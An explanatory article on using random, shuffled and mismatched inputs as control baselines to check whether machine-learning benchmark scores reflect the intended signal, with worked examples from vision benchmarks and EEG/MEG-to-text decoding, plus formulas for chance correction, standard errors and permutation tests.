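# Random and shuffled inputs as control baselines in machine-learning benchmarks

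## What a benchmark score is supposed to show, and what a control adds

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning models. It usually comes with a claim that a good score shows a particular ability, such as recognizing what is in a photograph or decoding a recording of brain activity. The information that the benchmark should require is its intended signal. A control baseline tests a model without that signal. The experimenter removes the signal or replaces it with noise, random symbols or material from another example, and leaves the rest of the test unchanged. The altered version is a control input. If a model scores nearly as well on control inputs as on real ones, there is little evidence that it needed the signal.

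*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems until people discovered that its owner was unconsciously cueing the right answers. The answers were correct, but it was a mistake to infer from them that the horse could do arithmetic. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes control conditions as a chance to rule out a plausible "null" hypothesis, the explanation that existing theories would predict. For a benchmark, the null hypothesis is that the model found the answers without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

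### From examples to a score

To train and test a machine-learning model, researchers typically collect inputs with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the animal in each, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The model learns from the training set by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It has not seen the examples in the test set, so a good result there shows that it did more than memorise. The usual measure is accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, define a benchmark as a dataset plus such a metric, framed as an indicator of progress on some broader task. Many benchmarks for today's large models consist of only a test set, because the models have already been trained on huge amounts of general material.

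A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Models that accept images commonly do something similar with small patches of the picture. Each layer then turns these lists into new lists, and any such internal list is a representation of the input. An experimenter can therefore insert a control at several points, by blanking out a photograph, feeding in random tokens or overwriting a representation partway through the computation.

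### Shortcuts

A high benchmark score shows that a model used the intended signal only if the questions can't be answered without it. This premise often goes unstated, and it needs its own evidence. It is part of what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Benchmark designers often don't establish this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), citing a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports that more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or didn't define it, and that slightly under half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it.

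A benchmark score depends on everything in the test that predicts the right answer, whether or not the designers intended it. VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*, has over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "2" is the correct answer to more than half of its counting questions, such as "How many cabinets are in this room?" A program that always replies "2" would get most of these questions right without the video. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in a dataset without the intended signal, is called a shortcut.

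Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a decision rule that exploits such a pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the pattern a "shortcut opportunity" and describes shortcuts as rules that earn good scores on ordinary benchmarks but stop working when the test conditions get harder. In the paper's toy example, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these pictures did very well on new ones with the same layout. It fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

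An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same regularities. A model could have classified the original pictures equally well by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and any of these rules, among possible others, would have scored well on such a test set.

Language models add a further complication because they can use knowledge from outside the benchmark. Brown and colleagues distinguish statistical shortcuts, which come from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers, from knowledge-based shortcuts. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video from the knowledge that most refrigerators are about the same height.

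### Three reference points

A score is high only relative to some reference point, and three different reference points tend to be called "chance" or "baseline".

Uniform chance is the accuracy expected from picking among the options at random, which is 25% with four options. It doesn't depend on which answers are common.

A stricter comparison is the best score a model can get without looking at the input. For accuracy, this normally means always giving the most common answer. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, point out that a model with 90% accuracy on a two-class task may have learned nothing if predicting "zero" every time does as well. Among all possible programs that ignore the input, one happens to output the exact answer key, so they exclude it by averaging over every possible order of the test examples.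 They then prove which input-free strategy is best.

How a model is judged can depend on whether its score is compared with chance or with always giving the most common answer. Yang and colleagues reported both baselines for VSI-Bench, and 7 of the 12 open-source models they tested scored below chance. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same two baselines in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, which tests whether models can follow events through a video. Only Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.0 Flash beat the most-common-answer baseline, and only by a modest margin.

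The score on a control input is an even more demanding baseline, because the model still receives everything except the intended signal. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The paper recommends reporting this options-only score as a stronger alternative to that baseline.

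Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions about photographs, and option C is correct for 320 of them. The control replaces each photograph with random noise.

| How the answers arise | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guessing (expected) | 250 | 25% |
| Always the commonest answer | 320 | 32% |
| Model with noise for an image | 580 | 58% |
| Model with the real image | 710 | 71% |

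The gap between 25% and 71% shows little more than that the model is not guessing uniformly. An uneven answer key accounts for the first 7 points, regardless of the model.

The 26-point gap between 32% and 58% shows that something other than the photographs predicts many of the answers. It could be the wording of the questions, implausible options, general knowledge, or the model's memory of the benchmark if its training text included it. The gap doesn't show which of these are responsible, but it does suggest that the benchmark is a much weaker test of vision than the 71% score implies.

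The last 13 points, from 58% to 71%, are the real–control gap. This gap is a net figure, so it does not show that the photograph mattered for exactly 130 questions. If the model got 200 questions right only with the photograph and 70 right only with the noise, the difference would still be 130. With these totals, the model could have got anywhere from 130 to 420 questions right only with the photograph. It may also have used the photograph on other questions to reach answers that it could have reached from the text alone.

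*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models that take in text, pictures and sound on four-option questions. With only the text, the models scored between 9 and 23 points above the 25% chance level, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points above it with the full input. Because these gains are measured from uniform chance, the text-only figure would include any points the models gained because some options were correct more often than others.

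### Four possible outcomes

A control score can stay about the same or fall, and the model may or may not have been using the intended signal on the real inputs. The experimenter sees only the score, so they cannot directly observe which of the four combinations occurred.

| | Model was using the signal | Model was not using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Control score holds** | Other information leads to the same answers once the signal is gone | The model relied on a shortcut all along |
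| **Control score falls** | The model needed the signal | The control removed the shortcut as well, or the odd input disrupted the model |

People usually read a control as if only the top right and bottom left cells existed, and that reading is often correct. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of 522 questions about what a picture or video clip implies without showing it. The best model, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% normally and 6.6% blind, with the pictures and clips removed. It answered only 4 questions correctly in all three blind attempts, and its blind successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where a guess is often right. Very little of the 53.6% can have come from the text alone.

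Even so, a fall in score shows only that the model needed something in the part that was removed. The star-and-moon network never used shape, but it too would drop to chance on blank pictures, because blanking a picture removes location as well as shape. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made the same point with text in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself, such as "Entailment". A model that sees only the hypotheses can do no better than chance, so the dataset looks sound by that test, even though a model that also sees the premises can read off every answer.

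That dataset is artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI, a real and widely used inference dataset. A model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6% and let the model solve 15% of the examples that had been considered "hard".

A model can score well on a control by inferring the missing input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the answer options from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and GPT-5 still got 55.7% right. The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks, but also attempts to guess the missing question. In the ARC sample, those guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was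 wrong. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, inferring a question from its answer options takes some knowledge of science, so the score alone doesn't show that the benchmark or the model is flawed.

### Claims about a dataset and claims about a model

Whether a dataset can be solved without the intended signal is easily confused with whether a particular model ignores that signal when it is available.

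A high control score from any model at least partly answers the first question, because it shows that the dataset can be solved to that extent without the information the control removes. A low score is weaker evidence, because another model might find a pattern that this one missed. Brown and colleagues tested the data, rather than a particular model, for such patterns. They trained a text-only model on part of a benchmark's test questions and scored it on the rest, then repeated this with a different part held out each time. Before this training, the model scored about what guessing would give, with 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had already filtered it to require vision. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar, so VSI-Bench contained far more that a model could learn without visual input.

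In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model given both sentences still relies mostly on the hypothesis. On SNLI, a model trained only on hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on both sentences reached 91%. They took examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model already got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and be wrong. The full-input model was right on about 73% of 300 such SNLI examples, but on only 42% of those where the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but cannot prove that it is.

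How much models rely on shortcuts also varies between datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, swapped one part of each input for the same part of an unrelated example and counted how often the model correctly changed its prediction. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models trained on only part of the input beat the score for always giving the most common answer by 32 to 71 points, so shortcuts were plentiful. Models trained on the full input still changed their prediction more than 95% of the time. On MNLI, another inference dataset, the rate for full-input models ranged from 47% to 82%, which suggests that several of them relied heavily on one sentence.

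Even a model that only checks whether two texts share words would get a high rate on this test, because unrelated texts share few. To detect this, an experimenter needs pairs that share most of their words but have different correct answers.

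## How a control input is built

An experimenter building a control input decides which signal to remove, what to replace it with, which other properties to preserve, and whether to train a new model on the altered inputs. Each choice can change the control score, sometimes by a lot. Much of the evidence comes from attempts to turn brain recordings into text, where researchers have tried most of the options.

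The recordings usually come from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. A person reads or hears a sentence during the recording, and a model then tries to produce that sentence.

### Choosing what to remove

Models that decode sentences from brain recordings rarely use the recording alone. Most include a language model, which can write a plausible sentence from very little input, and some also receive each word's start time. A claim that the model decodes brain activity requires its output to depend on the recording, so the control should remove only the recording.

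The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes tests of a system that used brain scans to score candidate wordings and a language model to keep the text coherent. When researchers replaced the brain-based scores with random ones, decoding fell to chance. When they instead erased the language model's record of the preceding text, performance dropped briefly and then recovered. The system therefore needed the brain data throughout, even with a strong language model.

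Choosing which input to replace is harder when one signal reaches the model by two routes. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Tokens to Language*, built a system that describes a picture from the EEG of a person looking at it. A classifier predicts the category of the pictured object from the EEG, and a language model receives the category name as text, along with a set of vectors computed from the same EEG. Replacing only the vectors tests whether the EEG adds detail beyond the category, because the language model can still write a reasonable sentence about a dog from the word "dog". To test whether the EEG matters at all, an experimenter has to replace it before it reaches the classifier.

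### Five replacements

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it keeps | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The signal and its slot in the input | The rest of the example | Other parts of the system may depend on the slot |
| A constant, such as zeros | All differences between examples | Size and format | The constant may not be neutral for the model |
| Random noise | The content of the signal | Size, plus any statistics built into the noise | The noise may be unlike anything in the training data |
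| A mismatched input | The link between the signal and the right answer | Realistic content and structure | The two examples may share information |
| A shuffled input | Order | The parts and how often each occurs | The parts alone may give away the answer |

Leaving the signal out can remove more than the experimenter intended. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate language-model agents that trade in a simulated market. The small model received the agents' written reasoning as vectors. During training, some of the slots for these vectors held ones the small model had produced itself, as they would when it later ran on its own. This version beat one retrained without the vectors by 2.2 percentage points, but removing the slots had also removed the practice with self-produced vectors. The gain remained when Niu and colleagues kept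 the slots and filled them with constant or shuffled content, so it came from the practice rather than the reasoning. The content did matter in a separate test where the model received the agents' recorded reasoning.

Replacing part of an input with a constant keeps its slot, but black or grey pixels are still an input, and a model may respond to them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that an image classifier confidently predicted classes for most of the replacements they tried, even when the replacement filled the whole image. They were studying methods that rank pixels by importance, which are often tested by replacing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how quickly the prediction weakens. They compared more than 15 methods, and how the methods ranked depended heavily on the replacement.

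They prove this happens even for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Setting an input *x* with weight *w* to zero lowers the output by *wx*. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the input changes the output by *w*/2 on average, whatever *x* was. Suppose the first input has weight 2 and value 0.1, and the second has weight 1 and value 1. Zeroing the first lowers the output by 0.2 and zeroing the second lowers it by 1, so the second seems more important. Adding noise to the first changes the output by 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the second, so the first seems more important.

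Random noise varies from example to example, as a real signal does, but it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Training puts little constraint on how a model handles such inputs. The model may produce gibberish or a confident wrong answer instead of making a sensible guess from the rest of the input. Its score then falls below what it could achieve without the signal, and the gap between the real and control scores exaggerates the signal's value. For this reason, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* treats a drop in score on noise alone as weak evidence that a model decodes brain activity.

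Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tried several replacement inputs on one system in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. The system scores possible words from MEG recordings and combines these with a language model's scores for how plausible the sentences are. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence, so lower is better.

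| Input to the system | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Noise with the statistics of MEG | 97.1% |
| Brain-based predictions exchanged between recordings | 88.3% |
| The correct recordings | 36.6% |

The brain data improve the result by 60.5 points over noise, 51.7 over exchanged predictions, and 37.2 over the language model alone. The smallest figure is the best estimate of what the recordings contribute, because the system did better with no brain input than with false input. The system gives weight to the brain-based scores whether or not they are right, so wrong scores make it reject sentences the language model would have chosen. Unfamiliar input can't fully explain the worse results, since the exchanged predictions came from real recordings.

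*Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* reports a similar pattern in text classifiers, which performed worse with added random noise than with text alone in all cases but one. A model with EEG can therefore beat a model with noise even if adding EEG doesn't improve on text alone.

A mismatched input is a real recording paired with the wrong label, so it avoids much of the problem of unfamiliarity. *Brain-to-text*, which decoded spoken phrases from electrodes on the surface of the brain, created mismatches by shifting the training recordings by half their length while leaving the labels in place. The shifted data kept the typical properties of brain activity, and every label was as common as before.

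Swapping inputs between examples is a weaker control when the examples have a lot in common. If both recordings are of someone reading film reviews, the wrong one may still help a model guess words like "movie". The score would then stay about the same even though the model was using the recording. Swapping recordings between different kinds of text removes this shared information, while swapping within one kind keeps it and tests whether the model uses finer detail.

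An experimenter can also replace the signal gradually. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blended each MEG recording with a mismatched one to test a method that pools evidence from neighbouring stretches of a sentence. Pooling raised accuracy by 8.6 points with unblended recordings. The gain fell to 6.6 points when the correct recording made up 75% of the blend, 2.7 points at 50% and 0.3 points at 25%. A steady decline like this is harder to attribute to an abrupt shift to unfamiliar input.

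A shuffled input keeps the parts of a single example but changes their order. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* compared its decoder with one trained on recordings shuffled in time. Shuffled recordings keep the same values, so a decoder that needed only the average strength of the signal would do equally well on them. "Shuffled" can also mean that examples have exchanged inputs, as in the "shuffled brain" condition of Jayalath and Parker Jones, which counts as mismatched input here.

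### What the replacement should preserve

If a control replaces brain recordings of varying length with noise that is always ten seconds long, a drop in score could come from losing the brain activity or from losing the variation in length. Giving the noise the same lengths as the recordings rules out the second explanation. If the score then holds, length may be a shortcut. The same reasoning applies to word frequency in a text, the balance of correct answers, and the format of a question.

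Input length strongly affected accuracy in one test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in which a model had to pick the next word or word piece in a sentence from MEG. Its accuracy was 90.6% with real recordings and 66.3% with noise of the same lengths, against 0.8% for random choice. When every input had the same fixed length, accuracy was 5.10% with real recordings and 1.53% with noise. The recordings still carried some signal, but most of the original 90.6% depended on sentence length. If the control had used noise of one fixed length while the recordings varied in length, all of that accuracy could have appeared to come from brain activity.

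Jayalath and Parker Jones found a less obvious cue in an influential MEG decoder. The decoder cuts out a three-second window from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together. Words usually start much less than three seconds apart, so the windows overlap. If the second word starts 0.2 seconds after the first, everything from 0.2 seconds onward in the first window appears again at the beginning of the second. A network can recover this interval by lining up the two copies. The interval is roughly the first word's duration, so a very short one makes "the" more likely than "government".

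To test this, they trained the decoder on artificial signals that had nothing to do with the brain:

| Signal given to the decoder | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Real MEG, all words in a sentence together | 22.3% |
| One continuous artificial signal, cut at the real word times | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| A separate artificial signal for each word | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |

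The measure averages the accuracy for each of the 50 most common words, so always giving the same word would score 2%. The continuous artificial signal preserved the overlap and scored almost exactly the same as the real recordings. If the experimenters had tested only separate noise for each word, they would have seen accuracy fall from 22.3% to 5.8% and might have concluded that the decoder was using brain activity. The remaining 5.8% may partly reflect where words fall in a sentence. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) warns that this cue can also inflate results.

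### Replacing at test time or retraining

A test-time control changes the input to a trained model. It shows how much that particular model depends on the signal, and it requires only another round of testing. Unfamiliar inputs cause the most trouble in this type of control.

In a retrained control, a new model learns from the control inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar. Its score measures how well a model can do on the dataset without the signal. As with the inference models trained only on hypotheses, a high score doesn't show that the original model ignored the signal. The timing study used artificial signals as retrained controls and found that timing was enough to reach 22%. Separate checks suggested that the decoder trained on real MEG relied on timing too. For example, its guesses tended to be words whose usual length matched that of the word the person had heard.

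The two controls can give different results. If the score falls sharply under the test-time control but stays high after retraining, the original model was sensitive to the input, but a model can get a high score without it. If neither control lowers the score, the signal accounts for little of it.

### Positive controls

A control score that doesn't fall is uninformative if the test could not have detected a difference. A positive control checks this with a case where the model is certain to need the intended signal. For a benchmark about photographs, it could be a few questions asking for a random number printed in the picture. A good model should answer these correctly with the real pictures and fail when noise replaces them. If it fails on both, the pictures may not be reaching it properly. If it succeeds on both, something is probably wrong with the replacement.

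Brain-decoding studies often use an "oracle" as a reference, which feeds the correct information into a later stage of the system. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) turns EEG into intermediate "anchors" and has a language model write a sentence from them. It compares random, EEG-derived and oracle anchors. The oracle can show that the language model makes good use of correct anchors, but it bypasses the EEG, so it can't show that the earlier stage can learn from a recording. A stricter positive control would add a different faint, artificial pattern to the recordings for each word and check that the usual training procedure learns to use it. Making the pattern fainter would then show how weak a signal the test can detect.

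### A worked case: EEG or noise, in all four combinations

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, applied both kinds of control to a well-known design for turning EEG into sentences. They used ZuCo, a dataset of EEG and eye-tracking recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word, the model receives 840 numbers that summarise the EEG recorded while the reader was looking at that word. A network converts these numbers into vectors, and BART, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, uses them to write the sentence. No sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

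The main measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many words or short phrases in the output also occur in the correct text. BLEU-1 works as follows:

1. Count the words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence. A repeated word counts at most as often as it occurs there.
2. Divide by the number of words in the output.
3. If the output is shorter than the correct sentence, multiply by a penalty, exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the correct sentence and *c* the length of the output.

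In practice, the counts cover the whole test set. BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 also count matching sequences of two to four words and take a geometric mean.

Suppose the correct sentence is "The film is a standard crime drama". The output "The movie is a crime story" matches on four of its six words, or 66.7%, and the penalty for being one word short lowers its BLEU-1 score to about 56%. The output "He was a member of the party" is unrelated, but it scores 29% because it matches on "a" and "the". A BLEU-1 score well above zero therefore doesn't show that an output conveys any of the correct sentence's meaning. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three EEG-to-text systems, using one reference text per sentence. The system with the highest BLEU-1 score, 11.9%, wrote the same sentence for every recording.

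How the model receives earlier words also matters. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. In normal use these are the model's own, so if it starts with "He was", it has to continue from there. With teacher forcing, the experimenter gives it the correct earlier words at every step, regardless of what it predicted. Even if its first guess is wrong, the model receives "The" before predicting the second word. By the last step it has "The film is a standard crime", and "drama" is an easy guess without any EEG. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a language model, but it makes no sense as a test of a communication device, because a person who can't speak has no correct sentence to supply.

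Jo and colleagues trained each model on EEG or random numbers, and tested it on either one. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for two language models, BART and T5.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, no teacher forcing | T5, no teacher forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 15.95 |
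| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 15.54 |

Teacher forcing nearly triples BART's score in every row, including the one for the model that never saw any EEG, so the increase comes from giving the model the correct earlier words. The scores around 40 that earlier papers reported with teacher forcing mostly measured how well a language model predicts the next word.

The comparison between EEG and noise is a separate result that holds with or without teacher forcing. BART's four scores differ by about 0.4 points in one case and 0.5 in the other, and the model trained and tested on EEG scores lowest in both. The EEG-trained model lost nothing when it received noise, so the possibility that noise disrupted it is not a concern here. It had apparently learned to make almost no use of the recording. The outputs are consistent with this. For one film review, the models trained on EEG and on noise produced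 exactly the same garbled words under teacher forcing. Without it, the EEG model wrote about someone's election to the US House of Representatives, and the noise model wrote about someone's degree in political science.

T5 is a possible exception. It scored 16.64 when trained and tested on EEG and 15.54 when trained and tested on noise, and the EEG-trained model lost 1.2 points when tested on noise. With a different mix of ZuCo reading tasks, the scores were 16.76 and 16.26, and the EEG-trained model lost 1.1 points. EEG scored higher both times, so the gap may be real. But scores also vary for reasons unrelated to decoding EEG. The T5 models trained on noise can't have learned to read EEG, yet testing them on EEG instead of noise raised the score by 0.4 points with one mix of tasks and lowered it by 0.4 with the other.

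Each of these figures is a single score without an error bar. To interpret the gap, one would need several training runs per condition and an estimate of how much it depends on the particular test sentences. If the gap remained, the next step would be to test T5 on mismatched EEG from the same reader and the same kind of text. People read the film reviews and the Wikipedia articles as separate tasks, so a model could gain a point just by distinguishing the EEG recorded in each.

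Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish film reviews from Wikipedia text using EEG. It was right 83.5% of the time, which they compare with 50% for chance. However, by Jo and colleagues' counts, only about a quarter of the examples in the ZuCo tasks they list are film reviews. If the test set had a similar mix, always answering "Wikipedia" would score about 75%.

The flat BART results show that these models didn't benefit measurably from these recordings, but EEG may still contain information about language. Without a positive control, it is impossible to tell whether the recordings lacked that information or the training procedure failed to extract it.

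### What later EEG-to-text tests found

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models, using noise for both training and testing, and could not statistically distinguish EEG from noise. Without teacher forcing, BLEU-1 was higher with EEG for four models and with noise for the other four. The T5 gap appeared again (16.59 against 15.50), and EEG-Conformer had a similar one (12.54 against 11.30). Because the dataset is the same, these results could still be specific to ZuCo.

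A new benchmark, COFETT, is based on the theory that EEG changes too much from one session to the next for models to learn from single readings. Two participants read Chinese sentences and silently recalled them over eight days, with 4 repetitions of some sentences and 16 of others. The main measure, replacing BLEU, was the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector representing the sentence's meaning. The eight models scored between 9.1% and 17.1% on this measure with EEG and between 1.4% and 6.5% with noise. On BLEU-1, EEG was ahead by only about 0.2 points or less. When new sentences replaced the repetitions, the correlation score with EEG dropped to within a point of the score with noise.

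This is better evidence for usable information in EEG than anything from ZuCo, but it has two problems. First, the training and test recordings came from different sessions with the same sentences, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence from training. Adding training sentences from outside the test set brought no improvement, which fits that explanation. Second, for all eight models, the noise correlations reported for COFETT match those for ZuCo to two decimal places, although one dataset is in Chinese and the other in English. Separate runs are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the paper may have reused the ZuCo figures. That would be a problem because a control needs to be run on the data it is meant to check.

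Repeated sentences also complicate an earlier MEG result. *NeuSpeech* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reported a BLEU-1 of 57.7 without teacher forcing, and 0.0 when the trained model received noise. A speech recogniser given the audio scored 67.8. The model clearly responded to its input. But the training set had 23,339 recordings, the whole dataset had only 661 distinct sentences, and the data were split by recording, so the same sentence could appear in both training and test sets. A noise control can't distinguish a model that decodes sentences from one that recognises which familiar sentence a recording belongs to, because both fail on noise. Testing on sentences absent from training would separate the two, and *NeuSpeech* describes its results on held-out material as relatively low.

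Wang and colleagues tested their own system, SemKey, on ZuCo without teacher forcing. When they replaced the EEG with noise at test time, SemKey produced gibberish, and the share of meaningful words it recovered fell from 2.71% to 0.04%. An older system scored 2.04% on both EEG and noise. The drop shows that SemKey is sensitive to its input, but it doesn't prove their claim that SemKey depends strictly on the brain signal, because a model can also break down when its input is unfamiliar. Their matching test is more convincing. Given SemKey's output and 24 candidate sentences, a text-similarity program picked the right sentence 16.2% of the time, against 4.2% by chance. As a positive control for the scoring, they also gave the program the correct sentence in place of SemKey's output, and it picked correctly 89.9% of the time. Mismatched recordings of other sentences with the same topic and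 length would help show how much of the 16.2% reflects a sentence's content and how much reflects only its topic or length.

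## Measuring the gap between real and control scores

The same drop from a real score to a control score can look large or small, depending on how the two are compared. The comparison also needs an error bar, because both scores vary somewhat with the questions, the noise and the training run.

### Difference, ratio and chance-corrected score

Let *A*_real be the accuracy with real inputs, *A*_control the accuracy with control inputs, and *c* the accuracy expected from chance. The table applies three formulas to the earlier photograph benchmark, where a model scored 71% with real images and 58% with noise on four-option questions. The last column shows the results for a yes/no benchmark on which a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 50% without the input.

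| Measure | Formula | Photographs (*c* = 25%) | Yes/no (*c* = 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | *A*_real − *A*_control | 13 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | *A*_control / *A*_real | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Chance-corrected real score | (*A*_real − *c*)/(1 − *c*) | 61.3% | 60% |
| Chance-corrected control score | (*A*_control − *c*)/(1 − *c*) | 44% | 0% |

The real–control gap is the real score minus the control score. Probing studies use a similar subtraction, called selectivity. Dividing the control score by the real score gives the share of the real score that remains under the control. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calls this ratio the mirage score when the control leaves out the image.

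The ratio of control score to real score is misleading when chance accuracy is high. A model that falls from 80% to 50% on yes/no questions retains 62.5% of its score, while one that falls from 80% to 10% on ten-option questions retains only 12.5%. Both models score at chance without the input, and the ratios differ only because of the number of options.

Chance correction removes this effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, with probability *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). *MuseBench* (Fan, Seo et al., 2026) uses a chance-adjusted accuracy for questions about the arts with four to eight options. *FactoryBench* (2026) allows corrected scores to go below zero, which distinguishes models that do worse than guessing from those that guess.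 It scores a wrong answer to a four-option question as −1/3, so a uniform guesser averages zero.

A model can rule out two options and guess between the others, so the corrected score isn't exactly the fraction of questions it knows. The score also depends on *c*. Setting *c* to 32%, the score for always giving the most common answer, lowers the corrected scores on the photograph benchmark to 57.4% and 38.2%.

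Dividing the corrected control score by the corrected real score fixes the yes/no example, where the retained share becomes 0%. But this ratio is unstable when the real score is close to chance. A model that scores 27% with photographs and 26% with noise would retain half its corrected score, a result that depends on a one-point difference.

### The standard error of a gap

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its designers could have written, so its scores have sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *A* on *n* independent questions as √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*). With 1,000 questions, that is 1.43 points for the 71% score and 1.56 for the 58% score. If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.43² + 1.56²), or 2.12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the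 gap would then be 13 ± 1.96 × 2.12 points, or 8.8 to 17.2 points.

In a control, however, the same model usually answers the same questions twice. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and much of that luck cancels in the subtraction. The paired standard error accounts for this by subtracting twice the covariance, which measures how far the two results rise and fall together:

SE = √((Var(real) + Var(control) − 2 Cov(real, control))/*n*)

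The standard error is simpler to calculate when answers are either right or wrong. Let *u* be the share of questions the model gets right only with the real input, and *v* the share it gets right only with the control. Then SE = √((*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²)/*n*). If the model got 200 questions right only with the photograph and 70 right only with noise, the standard error is 1.59 points and the interval narrows to 9.9–16.1. If it got 130 right only with the photograph and none right only with noise, the standard error is 1.06 points.

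Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. With the most extreme split these totals allow, 420 to 290, the standard error rises to 2.63, because the model tends to be right on different questions in the two conditions. To calculate the standard error, readers therefore need the answers to each question, or at least the split, as well as the two published accuracies.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful if ten of them are about the same photograph. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

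Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 points in a paired one. Pairing the models and averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to 2–4 points. However, the spread between repeated runs on the same questions is not a complete error bar, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which questions were chosen.

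### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. On the photograph benchmark it would work like this:

1. Score the model with every photograph attached to its own question.
2. Shuffle the photographs among the questions at random and score the model again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are *n* shuffled scores.
4. Count how many of them are at least as high as the real score, and call this number *b*.
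5. Calculate *p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *n*).

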